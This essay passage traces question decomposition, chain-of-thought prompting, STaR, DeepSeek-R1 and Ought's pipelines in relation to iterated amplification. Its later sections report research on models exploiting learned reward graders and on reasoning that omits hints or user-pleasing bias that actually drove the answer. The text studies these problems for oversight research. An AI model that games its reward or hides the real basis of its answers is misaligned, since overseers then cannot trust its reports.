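A larger context window can let a model read a whole book at once, but a person checking the summary still has to know the book. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, addressed this by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. They checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books, at a cost of $5,200. The readers found 91% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus faithful to the book, compared with 78% for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus worked with pieces of up to 180,000 tokens, long enough to hold most of these books whole, while GPT-4 worked with pieces of 2,048. The size of the pieces may not explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo, which worked with pieces of 100,000 tokens, did no better than GPT-4.

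About half of the false claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning about the story, which makes them hard to catch by looking up a passage. Kim and colleagues also tested models as checkers. The best method, which gave Claude 3 Opus the entire book and one claim at a time, was still too unreliable at spotting false claims to replace human readers. *LongNovel* (2026) offers a benchmark for detecting invented content in summaries of novel excerpts up to about 100,000 tokens long.

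Wu and colleagues used chapter summaries to help people judge summaries of whole books, but the later pipelines use them only to help the model write. Ou and Lapata also wanted human checks, but found it too expensive to hire people to read the books, so they checked the summaries of a single novel by hand.

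## Question decomposition in language research and where it came from

OpenAI's researchers said iterated amplification inspired their book summarizer. Researchers working on question answering also built systems that split hard questions into simpler ones, but most of them credited semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a formal query that a computer can run. Some of their work predates the 2018 amplification paper.

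### Questions as small programs

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used this approach to answer questions about pictures. Their system uses a parser to analyze each question's grammar, then connects small neural networks, called modules, that each do one job. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module finds the red shapes and another finds the circles. A third shifts attention to the area above the circles, a fourth keeps the places where that area and the red shapes overlap, and a fifth checks whether anything is left. The modules train together on the final answers, so nobody has to label the steps in between. The paper came out two months before Christiano first published HCH.

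Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, split questions into parts that a search engine could handle. In one example, the question is which city hosted the Euro 2012 football tournament and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. The first search, for the author, returns two candidates, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski. Two more searches give their birthplaces, Cardiff and Lviv. A fourth gives the host cities, which include Warsaw, Kiev and Lviv. The answer is Lviv, the only city on both lists.

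Few existing questions needed splitting, so Talmor and Berant made their own. They started from simple questions paired with database queries, used a program to make the queries more complex, and paid online workers to phrase the results in natural English. The resulting dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, has 34,689 questions. Splitting the questions raised the accuracy of the system's top answer from 20.8% to 27.5%. People with a search engine and four minutes per question answered 63% correctly.

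### Multi-hop questions

The questions in ComplexWebQuestions were somewhat artificial because a program had generated the queries. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected more natural ones by showing workers two related Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for a question that needed both, such as "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke before looking up his birthday. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the reader has to go from one text to another. The dataset has 112,779 questions. In the most common version of the task, a system receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight others.

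Yang and colleagues mentioned splitting as one way to answer questions of this kind. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced DecompRC, a system that does this. To answer "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?", DecompRC uses a neural network to choose where to cut the question. One piece becomes a question about who the player was, and the other becomes a question about that player's team, with a blank for the first answer. A model that can answer simple questions then finds Buddy Hield in one paragraph and the Sacramento Kings in another. The sub-questions reuse the words of the original question, so 400 labeled examples were enough to train the splitter.

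DecompRC got an F1 score of 70.6 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.1 for a similar model that didn't split questions. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match. The difference was much larger when the researchers reversed comparison questions, for example by changing "Who was born earlier" to "Who was born later". When they counted only the lower score from each pair of original and reversed questions, DecompRC got 55.8 and the other model got 19.3.

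Some of DecompRC's failures resemble those in Ought's film-review experiment. One question asked which animal races for a national title as part of a certain kind of college football game. The first sub-question asks only for the game. Several games fit, and only one includes an animal race, but a worker who sees just the first sub-question doesn't know that the race matters. Min and colleagues suggested supplying the original question along with each sub-question, which would give up some of the isolation that factored cognition calls for.

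Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, developed a general notation for splitting questions, modeled mainly on the database language SQL. "How many states border Colorado?" becomes three steps:

1. Return Colorado.
2. Return border states of #1.
3. Return the number of #2.

After some training, 64 online workers wrote 83,978 of these decompositions, which make up a collection called Break. They saw only the questions, not the texts, pictures or databases that held the answers. Experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 to be correct. People can therefore learn to split questions reliably without seeing the source material, at least when they can build each split from 13 standard operations. A model trained on Break did much worse, with 54% of its splits correct in a sample of 100.

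The results depended on the quality of the splits. In a harder version of HotpotQA, where the system has to find the paragraphs itself, the workers' splits raised the F1 score from 43.3 to 52.4. The trained model's splits raised it to 49.3, while splits made by simple grammar rules lowered it to 42.6.

HotpotQA is a weak test of whether hard thinking can be split into parts. Its questions usually need only two facts, and many can be answered from one paragraph. Min and colleagues classed 46% of the questions in their evaluation as solvable by models that can't combine information from different paragraphs.

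### Splitting questions without labeled examples

The clearest link between this field and iterated amplification is *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The researchers propose splitting a hard question into parts, having an existing model answer them, and combining the answers. They cite the 2018 amplification paper for the idea of using strong performance on simple questions to help answer harder ones. Christiano is the first person they thank for feedback. The lead author, Ethan Perez, had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety research.

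Their method itself comes from elsewhere. They wanted to train a splitter without paying people to write examples, so they first gathered about 10 million simple questions, mostly from the web. For each hard question q, a program looked for two simple questions, s₁ and s₂, with the highest value of

sim(q, s₁) + sim(q, s₂) − sim(s₁, s₂)

where sim measures how similar the wording of two questions is in meaning. The last term discourages the program from picking nearly the same question twice. Suppose two near-duplicates each have a similarity of 0.9 to q and 0.95 to each other. Their total is 0.85. Two more distinct questions, with a similarity of 0.7 to q and 0.2 to each other, total 1.2, so the program prefers them.

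The resulting pairs are only rough matches and are often about the wrong people or places. Perez and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from machine translation, where a model can learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without translated examples. They treated hard questions as one language and pairs of simple questions as the other. The model turns a pair of simple questions into a hard one, then learns to recover the original pair from it. It does the same in the other direction, and also learns to repair questions with missing or reordered words.

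An existing model answers the sub-questions, and another model uses those answers to answer the original question. This raised the F1 score on HotpotQA from 77.0 to 80.1, and from 67.1 to 77.1 on a version of the test with unfamiliar paragraphs. With DecompRC's splits, which had required labeled examples, the same system scored 79.8 on the original test.

The final model received each sub-question together with the sentence that contained its answer. In further tests, the gain disappeared when the model received only the sub-questions, but with only the sentences it scored 80.2, as well as it did with both. Splitting the questions therefore helped mainly by finding relevant sentences. Break's decompositions had also helped the system find text, raising the share of questions for which it found both necessary paragraphs from 46% to 59%.

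The sub-questions were also sometimes badly formed. One hard question asked how many copies of Roald Dahl's variation on a popular anecdote had sold. The splitter produced "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?", and the existing model found a sentence about the sales of all his books. The system answered "more than 250 million", although it had correctly identified the work as a single short story through another sub-question.

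Perez and colleagues used amplification's general strategy but not its training loop. They trained their final model on HotpotQA's known answers instead of an overseer's judgments. The model also receives the original question and all the paragraphs. They did not train a model to answer without the sub-questions and then repeat the process.

### Prompting methods of 2022

By 2022, large language models could learn a task from a few examples in a prompt (the text they receive as input), so researchers no longer had to train a separate model to split questions.

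Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model break a problem into simpler questions and then answer them in order. In their example, the problem is to find how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The model first answers how many Anna has (7), then how many they have together (12). In the standard form of the method, each question is a separate call to the model, but the input includes all the earlier questions and answers. The process is therefore more like one person keeping notes than a group of workers who each see a single task.

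The best-known result comes from SCAN, a test in which a system translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions. When the test commands required longer sequences than the examples did, least-to-most prompting got 99.7% right. Chain-of-thought prompting, which shows worked reasoning in its examples but has no separate stage for splitting up the problem, got 16.2%. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, least-to-most prompting led by only 62.4% to 60.9%, though the gap grew to about six points on problems that need at least five steps.

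Word problems are harder to split than SCAN commands. Zhou and colleagues found that once a person supplied a good split, the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems it had previously failed. They remark that someone who knows how to break a problem into parts they can solve has in effect solved it. Stuhlmüller had already raised this difficulty for factored cognition. Zhou and colleagues also found that their prompts didn't transfer well. A prompt with examples of splitting math problems didn't teach the model to split a common-sense question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

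Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most" from educational psychology, where it describes teaching a skill through a progressive series of prompts. They cite Perez and colleagues, mainly to explain how their own method differs, but they don't cite the amplification paper or Ought.

Another method from 2022, self-ask, has the model write a follow-up question and answer it before going on. Given the question about Radiohead's singer, the model could first write "Who is Radiohead's singer?", answer "Thom Yorke", and then write "When was Thom Yorke born?" Ofir Press led the work, and DecompRC's lead author, Sewon Min, was a co-author.

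*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the separate workers of factored cognition. One prompt teaches a model to split a task and send each part to a suitable helper, which can be the same model with a different prompt, a search engine, or another splitter. For example, to answer which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in, the system first finds which company made it (Mack Rides) and then which country that company is from (Germany). Each helper has its own examples, so developers can test and replace it separately.

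On GSM8K, decomposed prompting raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6%, mainly by adding a second call to extract the answer rather than by splitting the math. Without that call, the model often reasoned correctly but stated its answer in a form that the grading program missed. Splitting helped more directly on a task that asks for, say, the third letter of each word in a list. Decomposed prompting stayed close to 100% accuracy as the lists grew, while chain-of-thought prompting got worse. Results were mixed on questions that required a search. With the largest model, splitting did no better on HotpotQA than searching with the whole question.

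Khot and colleagues say they took particular inspiration from Text Modular Networks, an earlier system by some of the same researchers that learned to write questions for existing models. They place their work in the same line of research as neural module networks, ComplexWebQuestions, DecompRC and the paper by Perez and colleagues. They don't cite the amplification paper or Ought. Christiano appears in their references only as one of twenty co-authors of a paper on training language models with human feedback.

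### Explicit decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Language models no longer need special training, or even examples, to split a question. *Transforming Questions and Documents for Semantically Aligned Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system in which general-purpose models such as GPT-4o split multi-hop questions from an instruction alone. A current model can also split a question implicitly while answering it, so a separate splitting stage has to offer some further benefit.

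Question decomposition is still used in document search. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) addresses a familiar failure, in which the search for a sub-question returns nothing useful because the sub-question lacks the name found in the previous step. It ensures that the name appears in every sub-question that needs it. *Dep-Search* (2026) reuses Break's notation to track which steps depend on which. It compares three ways of splitting questions, and the one that ignored these dependencies scored lowest.

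*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tests models that answer from memory, either directly or through a fixed, correct set of sub-questions. Splitting the questions did not supply facts the models lacked, but it did help them answer "I don't know". In iterated amplification, a helper that answers "I don't know" is much more useful than one that guesses, because the overseer may have no other way to detect a wrong reply.

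*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) is closer in structure to amplification than the prompting methods are. The current model answers a whole question by working through two to four sub-questions in order, using its earlier answers to fill in later sub-questions. The evaluation then tests whether the model can answer whole questions directly, which resembles distillation. But the sub-questions come with the dataset, so no overseer decides how to divide a question.

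### Influence and independence

| Work | Main source of the idea | Connection to amplification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreas and colleagues, neural module networks | Semantic parsing | Published before HCH | Independent |
| Talmor and Berant, ComplexWebQuestions | Semantic parsing | No citation or thanks | Independent |
| Min and colleagues, DecompRC | Semantic parsing | No citation or thanks | Independent |
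| Wolfson and colleagues, Break | Database languages and semantic parsing | No citation or thanks | Independent |
| Perez and colleagues | Amplification, earlier question splitting and machine translation | Cite the 2018 paper and thank Christiano | Influenced |
| Zhou and colleagues, least-to-most prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Cite Perez and colleagues | Independent, with an indirect link |
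| Self-ask | Question answering, judging by its authors | Unclear | Undetermined |
| Khot and colleagues, decomposed prompting | Text Modular Networks | Cite Perez and colleagues | Independent, with an indirect link |

Amplification probably had some influence on Perez and colleagues, since they cite it for their central idea and had feedback from its inventor. But they could have taken the same strategy from DecompRC, which they also cite, and added the reference to amplification later.

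The judgments of independence are also uncertain, because researchers pick up ideas from talks and conversations they never cite, and may leave out a source they consider too distant. Perez and colleagues also thank Jonathan Berant, a co-author of both ComplexWebQuestions and Break, and Sewon Min, so the two groups were in contact by early 2020. The acknowledgments don't show whether anyone discussed amplification, or whether it affected what Berant and Min did next. ComplexWebQuestions, at least, came out in March 2018, before Ought had presented factored cognition in public.

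## Chain of thought and reasoning models

In chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps in one continuous text and then gives its answer. Unlike least-to-most prompting, it has no separate stage for splitting the problem. Reasoning models later developed from this method.

### From scratchpads to prompts

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, do a fixed amount of computation before producing each token, so a model that has to answer at once can't spend longer on a harder problem. To address this, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had the model use a scratchpad, a stretch of text in which it works before it answers. The scratchpad gives the model more time and a place to keep partial results. To add 29 and 57, for example, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer,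 86.

Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Models that wrote out the steps learned the task once they were large enough, and the larger ones also got better at nine- and ten-digit sums. Models that had to answer directly failed at every size tested, up to a billion parameters.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that very large models don't need this training if the prompt includes a few worked examples. One test problem concerns a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight examples with reasoning raised the score of PaLM, a Google model and the largest they tested, from 17.9% to 56.9% on the GSM8K word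 problems. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with chain of thought than without it.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the content of the steps mattered. A smaller Google model, LaMDA, solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems without reasoning and 14.3% with it. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So extra tokens alone didn't help, and neither did reasoning that came too late to affect the answer.

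Neither paper cites the amplification paper, HCH or Ought. Nye and colleagues built on earlier research on teaching neural networks to execute programs and to vary how long they compute. Wei and colleagues credit work from 2017 that trained models to explain their solutions to math problems in words, and they also cite the scratchpad paper by Nye and colleagues. They describe chain of thought as a way to decompose problems, but they compare it to one person working through a math problem, not to a group. Judging by citations alone, chain of thought arose independently of amplification.

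### One worker and one page of notes

A person in HCH given the cafeteria problem might ask one helper for 23 − 20 and then ask another to add 6 to the answer. Neither helper would know that the question was about apples, and the person would decide what to ask and how to use the replies. In a chain of thought, one model writes every step with the whole question and all its earlier steps in view, and no overseer looks at a step before the model writes the next. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scratchpads keep intermediate results available but don't constrain or check the move from one result to the next.

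The steps in a chain of thought share one context, which prevents some of the errors caused by splitting a task. OpenAI's book summarizer mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal because it saw only one passage, and a model that sees the whole chapter is more likely to get this right. But a shared context also allows a misleading phrase in the question to influence every step. Chain of thought has no equivalent of low-bandwidth oversight, which limits each overseer to a small, checkable input.

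An HCH tree grows exponentially with its depth, while a chain of thought grows one token at a time and has to fit in the model's context window.

### Thinking time in place of copies

There is still a good case that reasoning models resemble iterated amplification. A model that reasons at length usually does better than the same model answering at once. A developer could treat the slow answer as the amplified one and train the model to give it immediately. The improved model could then reason from better first guesses, and the cycle could repeat. Thinking time would replace the extra copies of the model, which is a small change because the copies in the 2018 method can also work one after another.

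Researchers have tried parts of this cycle. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites two works that used decomposition to improve a model's answers and then trained the model to give the improved answers directly. They are the 2018 amplification paper and a 2022 paper by Snell, Klein and Zhong on distilling into a model what it does when given a helpful prompt.

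*π²* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model with adjustable reasoning effort, on reasoning that the model had written itself. At low effort, its average score on questions about long texts rose from 37.95 to 42.35. At high effort, its score did not improve and was between 47 and 49 both before and after training. The training thus closed less than half of the gap between low and high effort. Low-effort answers still involved some reasoning, so this was only a step toward distillation in the 2018 sense, which removes the intermediate steps altogether.

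In an earlier negative result, Nye and colleagues took a model that had learned long addition with a scratchpad and trained it to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never used a scratchpad. This may be because long addition doesn't fit into a single step for models of that size, just as a small network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call.

### STaR and the answer key

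The best-known line of work made a different choice. It kept the reasoning and trained models to reason better. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a loop with four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set.
2. A program compares the answers with an answer key and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
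3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning toward it. The program keeps this reasoning if it reaches the answer, and removes the hint.
4. A fresh copy of the original model trains on everything the program kept. The result starts the next round.

The model gets hints because it learns nothing from questions it never answers correctly. Without them, it generally couldn't add numbers of a given length until it had learned to add shorter ones. Similarly, in the 2018 amplification experiments, X learned low powers of a permutation before high ones. With hints, the model could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once.

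Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 72.5%, almost matching a 30 times larger GPT-3 model trained on the answers alone. On GSM8K the gain was smaller in absolute terms, from 5.8% with answer-only training to 10.7% with STaR.

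The loop approximately maximizes

J = Σᵢ P(the model's answer to question i matches the key)

and nothing in this formula measures the quality of the reasoning. Wei and colleagues give an example of how the two can come apart. Of 36 penguins on the snow, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave, and the question is how many remain. LaMDA worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then gave 12 as the answer without subtracting anything. The answer is right because the remaining third is also 12. STaR's program would have kept this reasoning as a good example.

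Such accidents are more common on multiple-choice tests, where a guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Some of STaR's correct answers came with reasoning that only restated the question, in the form "the answer must have this property, this option has it, so this is the answer". When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's output more varied to collect more correct answers, a larger share of those answers had bad reasoning, and the trained models got worse. The filter still did some good, since people in a small trial were 30% more likely to prefer STaR's reasoning to reasoning from ordinary prompting.

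Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration, the loop between search and a neural network used in AlphaZero, as an inspiration for STaR, but they don't cite Christiano. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the core of STaR as sampling and verification, which requires correct answers but not examples of correct reasoning.

### DeepSeek-R1

Nye and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning could teach models to use a scratchpad, with a reward for correct answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, did this on a large scale at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received no human examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to marking where the reasoning began and ended. A program checked each answer against a known solution or, for code, by running it on tests.

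For each question, the model made 16 attempts. Training then compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer earns 1 point, and all attempts have the correct format. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the right attempts and −0.6 for the wrong ones. Because A applies to the whole attempt, training reinforces a mistaken step in a successful attempt as much as a good one.

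During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how. At one point, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

Guo and colleagues deliberately left out human examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The safety argument for iterated amplification, by contrast, depends on preserving a person's way of reasoning.

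They also decided against using learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to grade final answers or individual steps, so the decision was not a judgment against step-level grading in particular. In their experience, models learned to exploit such graders during large-scale reinforcement learning. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a reward model's scores keep rising under heavy optimization after real quality has started to fall. The graders would also have needed retraining, which takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

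Because the reward did not depend on readability, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The researchers began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance. They also used learned reward models for general requests whose answers no program can check. The helpfulness score was based only on the final response, while the safety score also covered the reasoning. The researchers used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit them.

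They also trained smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's output and called this distillation. The smaller models learned to write out reasoning like the large model's, so this was not distillation in the 2018 sense.

Guo and colleagues argue that long reasoning works well because each step can build on earlier ones. On the AIME, a majority vote over 64 separate attempts raised the score of the non-reasoning model GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% with a single attempt. If this explanation is right, it counts against splitting such problems into independent tasks. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from building on earlier steps. Majority voting over independent attempts also helped DeepSeek-R1, raising its score to 86.7%.

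### Checkable answers and expert iteration

| Method | What does the slow work | What the model learns | What decides whether an answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification (2018) | A person with copies of the model | To give the team's answer directly | The person's judgment |
| AlphaZero | A search guided by the network | To choose the search's moves and forecast the result | The rules of the game |
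| STaR | The model, writing out its reasoning | To reason as it did when it was right | An answer key |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The model, writing out its reasoning | To reason in ways that are right more often | An answer key or a program's tests |

The last column groups STaR and R1-Zero with AlphaZero. All three have an external measure of success, which keeps them from drifting and means they don't need a trustworthy overseer to define a good answer. For example, an answer key for math problems works equally well whatever the values of the person who wrote it.

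The same feature limits where the method works. Guo and colleagues write that large-scale reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for tasks, such as writing, that lack a reliable way to check answers. Choosing between two transit designs is another such task. DeepSeek-R1 therefore succeeded on problems that iterated amplification was not mainly designed for.

Zelikman and colleagues briefly suggested a version of STaR that would be closer to amplification. The model would attempt each question many times, and the majority answer would replace the answer key. The training target would then come from the model's own combined attempts, as in amplification, but without human involvement. If most of the attempts made the same mistake, the model would be trained to repeat it in the next round.

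### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

People can use a chain of thought to supervise a model only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested in 2023 whether splitting questions into sub-questions makes reasoning more faithful. One of their questions was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely. In another version, it wrote sub-questions, such as what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is, and answered them in the same text. In the version closest to factored cognition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that did not contain the original question. In a final call, the model received the original question along with the sub-questions and their answers.

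They measured faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they cut the reasoning off at various points and counted how often the model's answer differed from its answer after the full reasoning. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. If the answer depends on the reasoning, both changes should often alter it. They also added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned this remark, so any loss of accuracy meant that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

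| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that differed when the reasoning was cut short | – | 10.8% | 11.7% | 20.5% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

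Answering sub-questions in separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on all three tests, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with chain of thought. That drop is about two-thirds of chain of thought's gain over direct answers. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, a known problem in question splitting.

Writing sub-questions made the model much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, even in a single context. However, it did not protect the model from the user's suggestion, which reduced accuracy more than it did with ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts reduced the suggestion's effect, because a sub-question about the size of a kangaroo's pouch does not include the user's belief. Some of the effect remained, probably because the final call still included the suggestion. When the user was wrong, separate contexts were also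 more accurate than chain of thought, at 72.6% compared with 64.7%.

This is direct evidence that keeping workers apart helps, but it comes from a single early model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The tests are also indirect, because a model that notices and corrects an inserted mistake will keep its answer and so appear to have ignored its reasoning. In a second test of bias, where the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A, the three methods hardly differed.

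The study has clear links to amplification. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite the 2018 paper and Ought's factored cognition, and they thank Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper. Ethan Perez, who led the 2020 work on splitting questions without labeled examples, set the project's direction.

### What reasoning models leave out

Later research applied similar tests to models trained to reason at length. A common test puts a hint to the answer in the question and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models that used the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but far from perfect. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that one comparison behind this view, which included DeepSeek-R1, used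 a single set of questions and only hints that invited the model to agree with the user.

Faithfulness also depends on the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), several researchers have found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. This fits Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which LaMDA lost its gain on word problems when dots replaced the reasoning steps. Using a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the low rate of faithfulness for hints may not carry over to hard problems. On easier questions, the reasoning can be for show. Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

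This is only partly reassuring for an overseer. If a model couldn't have found a long proof without writing it down, the text probably shows much of how the model got there. But a bias toward what the user wants to hear doesn't require long reasoning, so a model can act on it without mentioning it.

Some researchers are looking for better tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the reasoning named as decisive. If a model cites low income as its reason for refusing a loan, for example, the tester raises the income and sees whether the decision changes. Models could also be trained to pass this test, so that they learn to write reasoning that predicts their behavior. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead compares the written steps with the model's internal states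 as it writes them. Its hypothesis is that faithful and unfaithful reasoning develop differently inside the network, which would let a tester detect omissions that the text doesn't reveal.

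## Ought's decomposition pipelines

It is hard to tell whether a chain of thought is faithful, because nothing forces the model to use what it has written. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe a way around part of this problem. If one call to a model writes the reasoning, and a second call receives that reasoning but nothing else that would let it solve the task, the answer must depend on the reasoning. They worked at Ought, which by then had stopped running experiments with people and was building decomposition pipelines of this kind.

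### From people to programs

Ought always intended its experiments with people to lead to models that could take over the work. In 2019 it tested automatic decomposition by using GPT-2 to break questions from ComplexWebQuestions into sub-questions, sending those to Google and combining the results. This method answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

The experiments on judging arguments ended that year. Ought then built Elicit, which at first helped forecasters record and update their probabilities and was to be automated gradually. The team found that forecasters needed help with research more than they needed forecasting software, and in 2021 it turned Elicit into an assistant for searching scientific literature. Elicit answered a user's question through a chain of about ten subtasks, such as ranking papers and summarizing what each abstract said about the question.

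One of Ought's founders called this a natural continuation of the work with people, now that language models could do the small tasks. Ought considered systems trained only on their final results more dangerous, and wanted to show that systems built from understandable steps could compete with them. In early 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought the step-based systems were ahead because models were too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. They expected that lead to disappear unless developers got much better tools for building step-based systems.

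### Recipes and traces

Ought released two such tools in 2022. One was a tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), which teaches programmers to write "recipes", short programs that split a task into calls to a model. A person can also type each answer in place of the model, or review and edit the model's answer, so the same recipe works for an experiment with people.

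One recipe implements amplification and cites the 2018 paper. Its example question is what effect creatine, a supplement popular with athletes, has on cognition. The model writes sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call answers the original question with those answers in view. A depth setting determines whether the sub-questions get sub-questions of their own. With five sub-questions each time, the number of calls c at depth d is

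c(0) = 1

c(d) = 2 + 5 × c(d − 1)

which makes 7 calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3.

Without sub-questions, the model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. At depth 1 it called the evidence mixed, and at depth 2 inconclusive. The deeper answers are more cautious, but the model answered without looking anything up, and the tutorial doesn't check which answer is right. The decomposition was also poor. One sub-question, "How does creatine affect cognition?", nearly repeated the original question, and the answer to another, about side effects, discussed benefits instead.

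In another recipe, the model checks a solution to a word problem in which 16 people share eight dozen cookies. Shown only the correct answer, 6 each, the model gave it a 7% chance of being right. With the reasoning included, this rose to 32%. When the model judged the four steps of the reasoning one at a time, it gave them 76%, 57%, 51% and 83% chances of being correct, which multiply to 18%, although every step was correct. Stuhlmüller and colleagues leave it as an exercise to work out how to become confident in an answer under these conditions.

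The other tool was the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which records every call a recipe makes and displays the record, called a trace, as a tree. A trace can cover thousands of calls. A developer can open any node to read the exact prompt and reply, or compare all the calls that did the same job.

### Finding the placebo

Reppert and colleagues used ICE to improve parts of Elicit. They started with a very simple pipeline and ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers. They then looked through the traces of wrong answers to find the step that had failed, changed that step and ran the pipeline again.

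One task concerned randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance. The pipeline had to report whether a trial used a placebo (an imitation of the treatment without the active ingredient) and, if so, what the placebo was. In the version Elicit was already using, a small ranking model picked the single paragraph that best matched the question, and a GPT-3 model answered from that paragraph alone. This version classified 71% of 48 trials correctly.

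All 14 of its mistakes were on trials that did have a placebo, and each time the ranking step had failed to find the clearest evidence. The chosen paragraph contained no sign of a placebo in ten cases and mentioned one only in passing in the other four. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, for example, the ranker chose a results paragraph that mentioned "the placebo group", but the paper described the placebo, a sugar solution, elsewhere.

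The researchers replaced this with a longer pipeline modeled on how they would decide the question themselves. Its steps are easiest to follow on a trial that gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo:

1. The model compares paragraphs two at a time to find the ones that best explain what the trial's arms were. Paragraph 12, on how the researchers assigned the communities, beats paragraph 7, which gives background.
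2. From the best paragraphs, the model extracts the arms: azithromycin and placebo.
3. It searches again for a description of each arm. The placebo arm received the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle.
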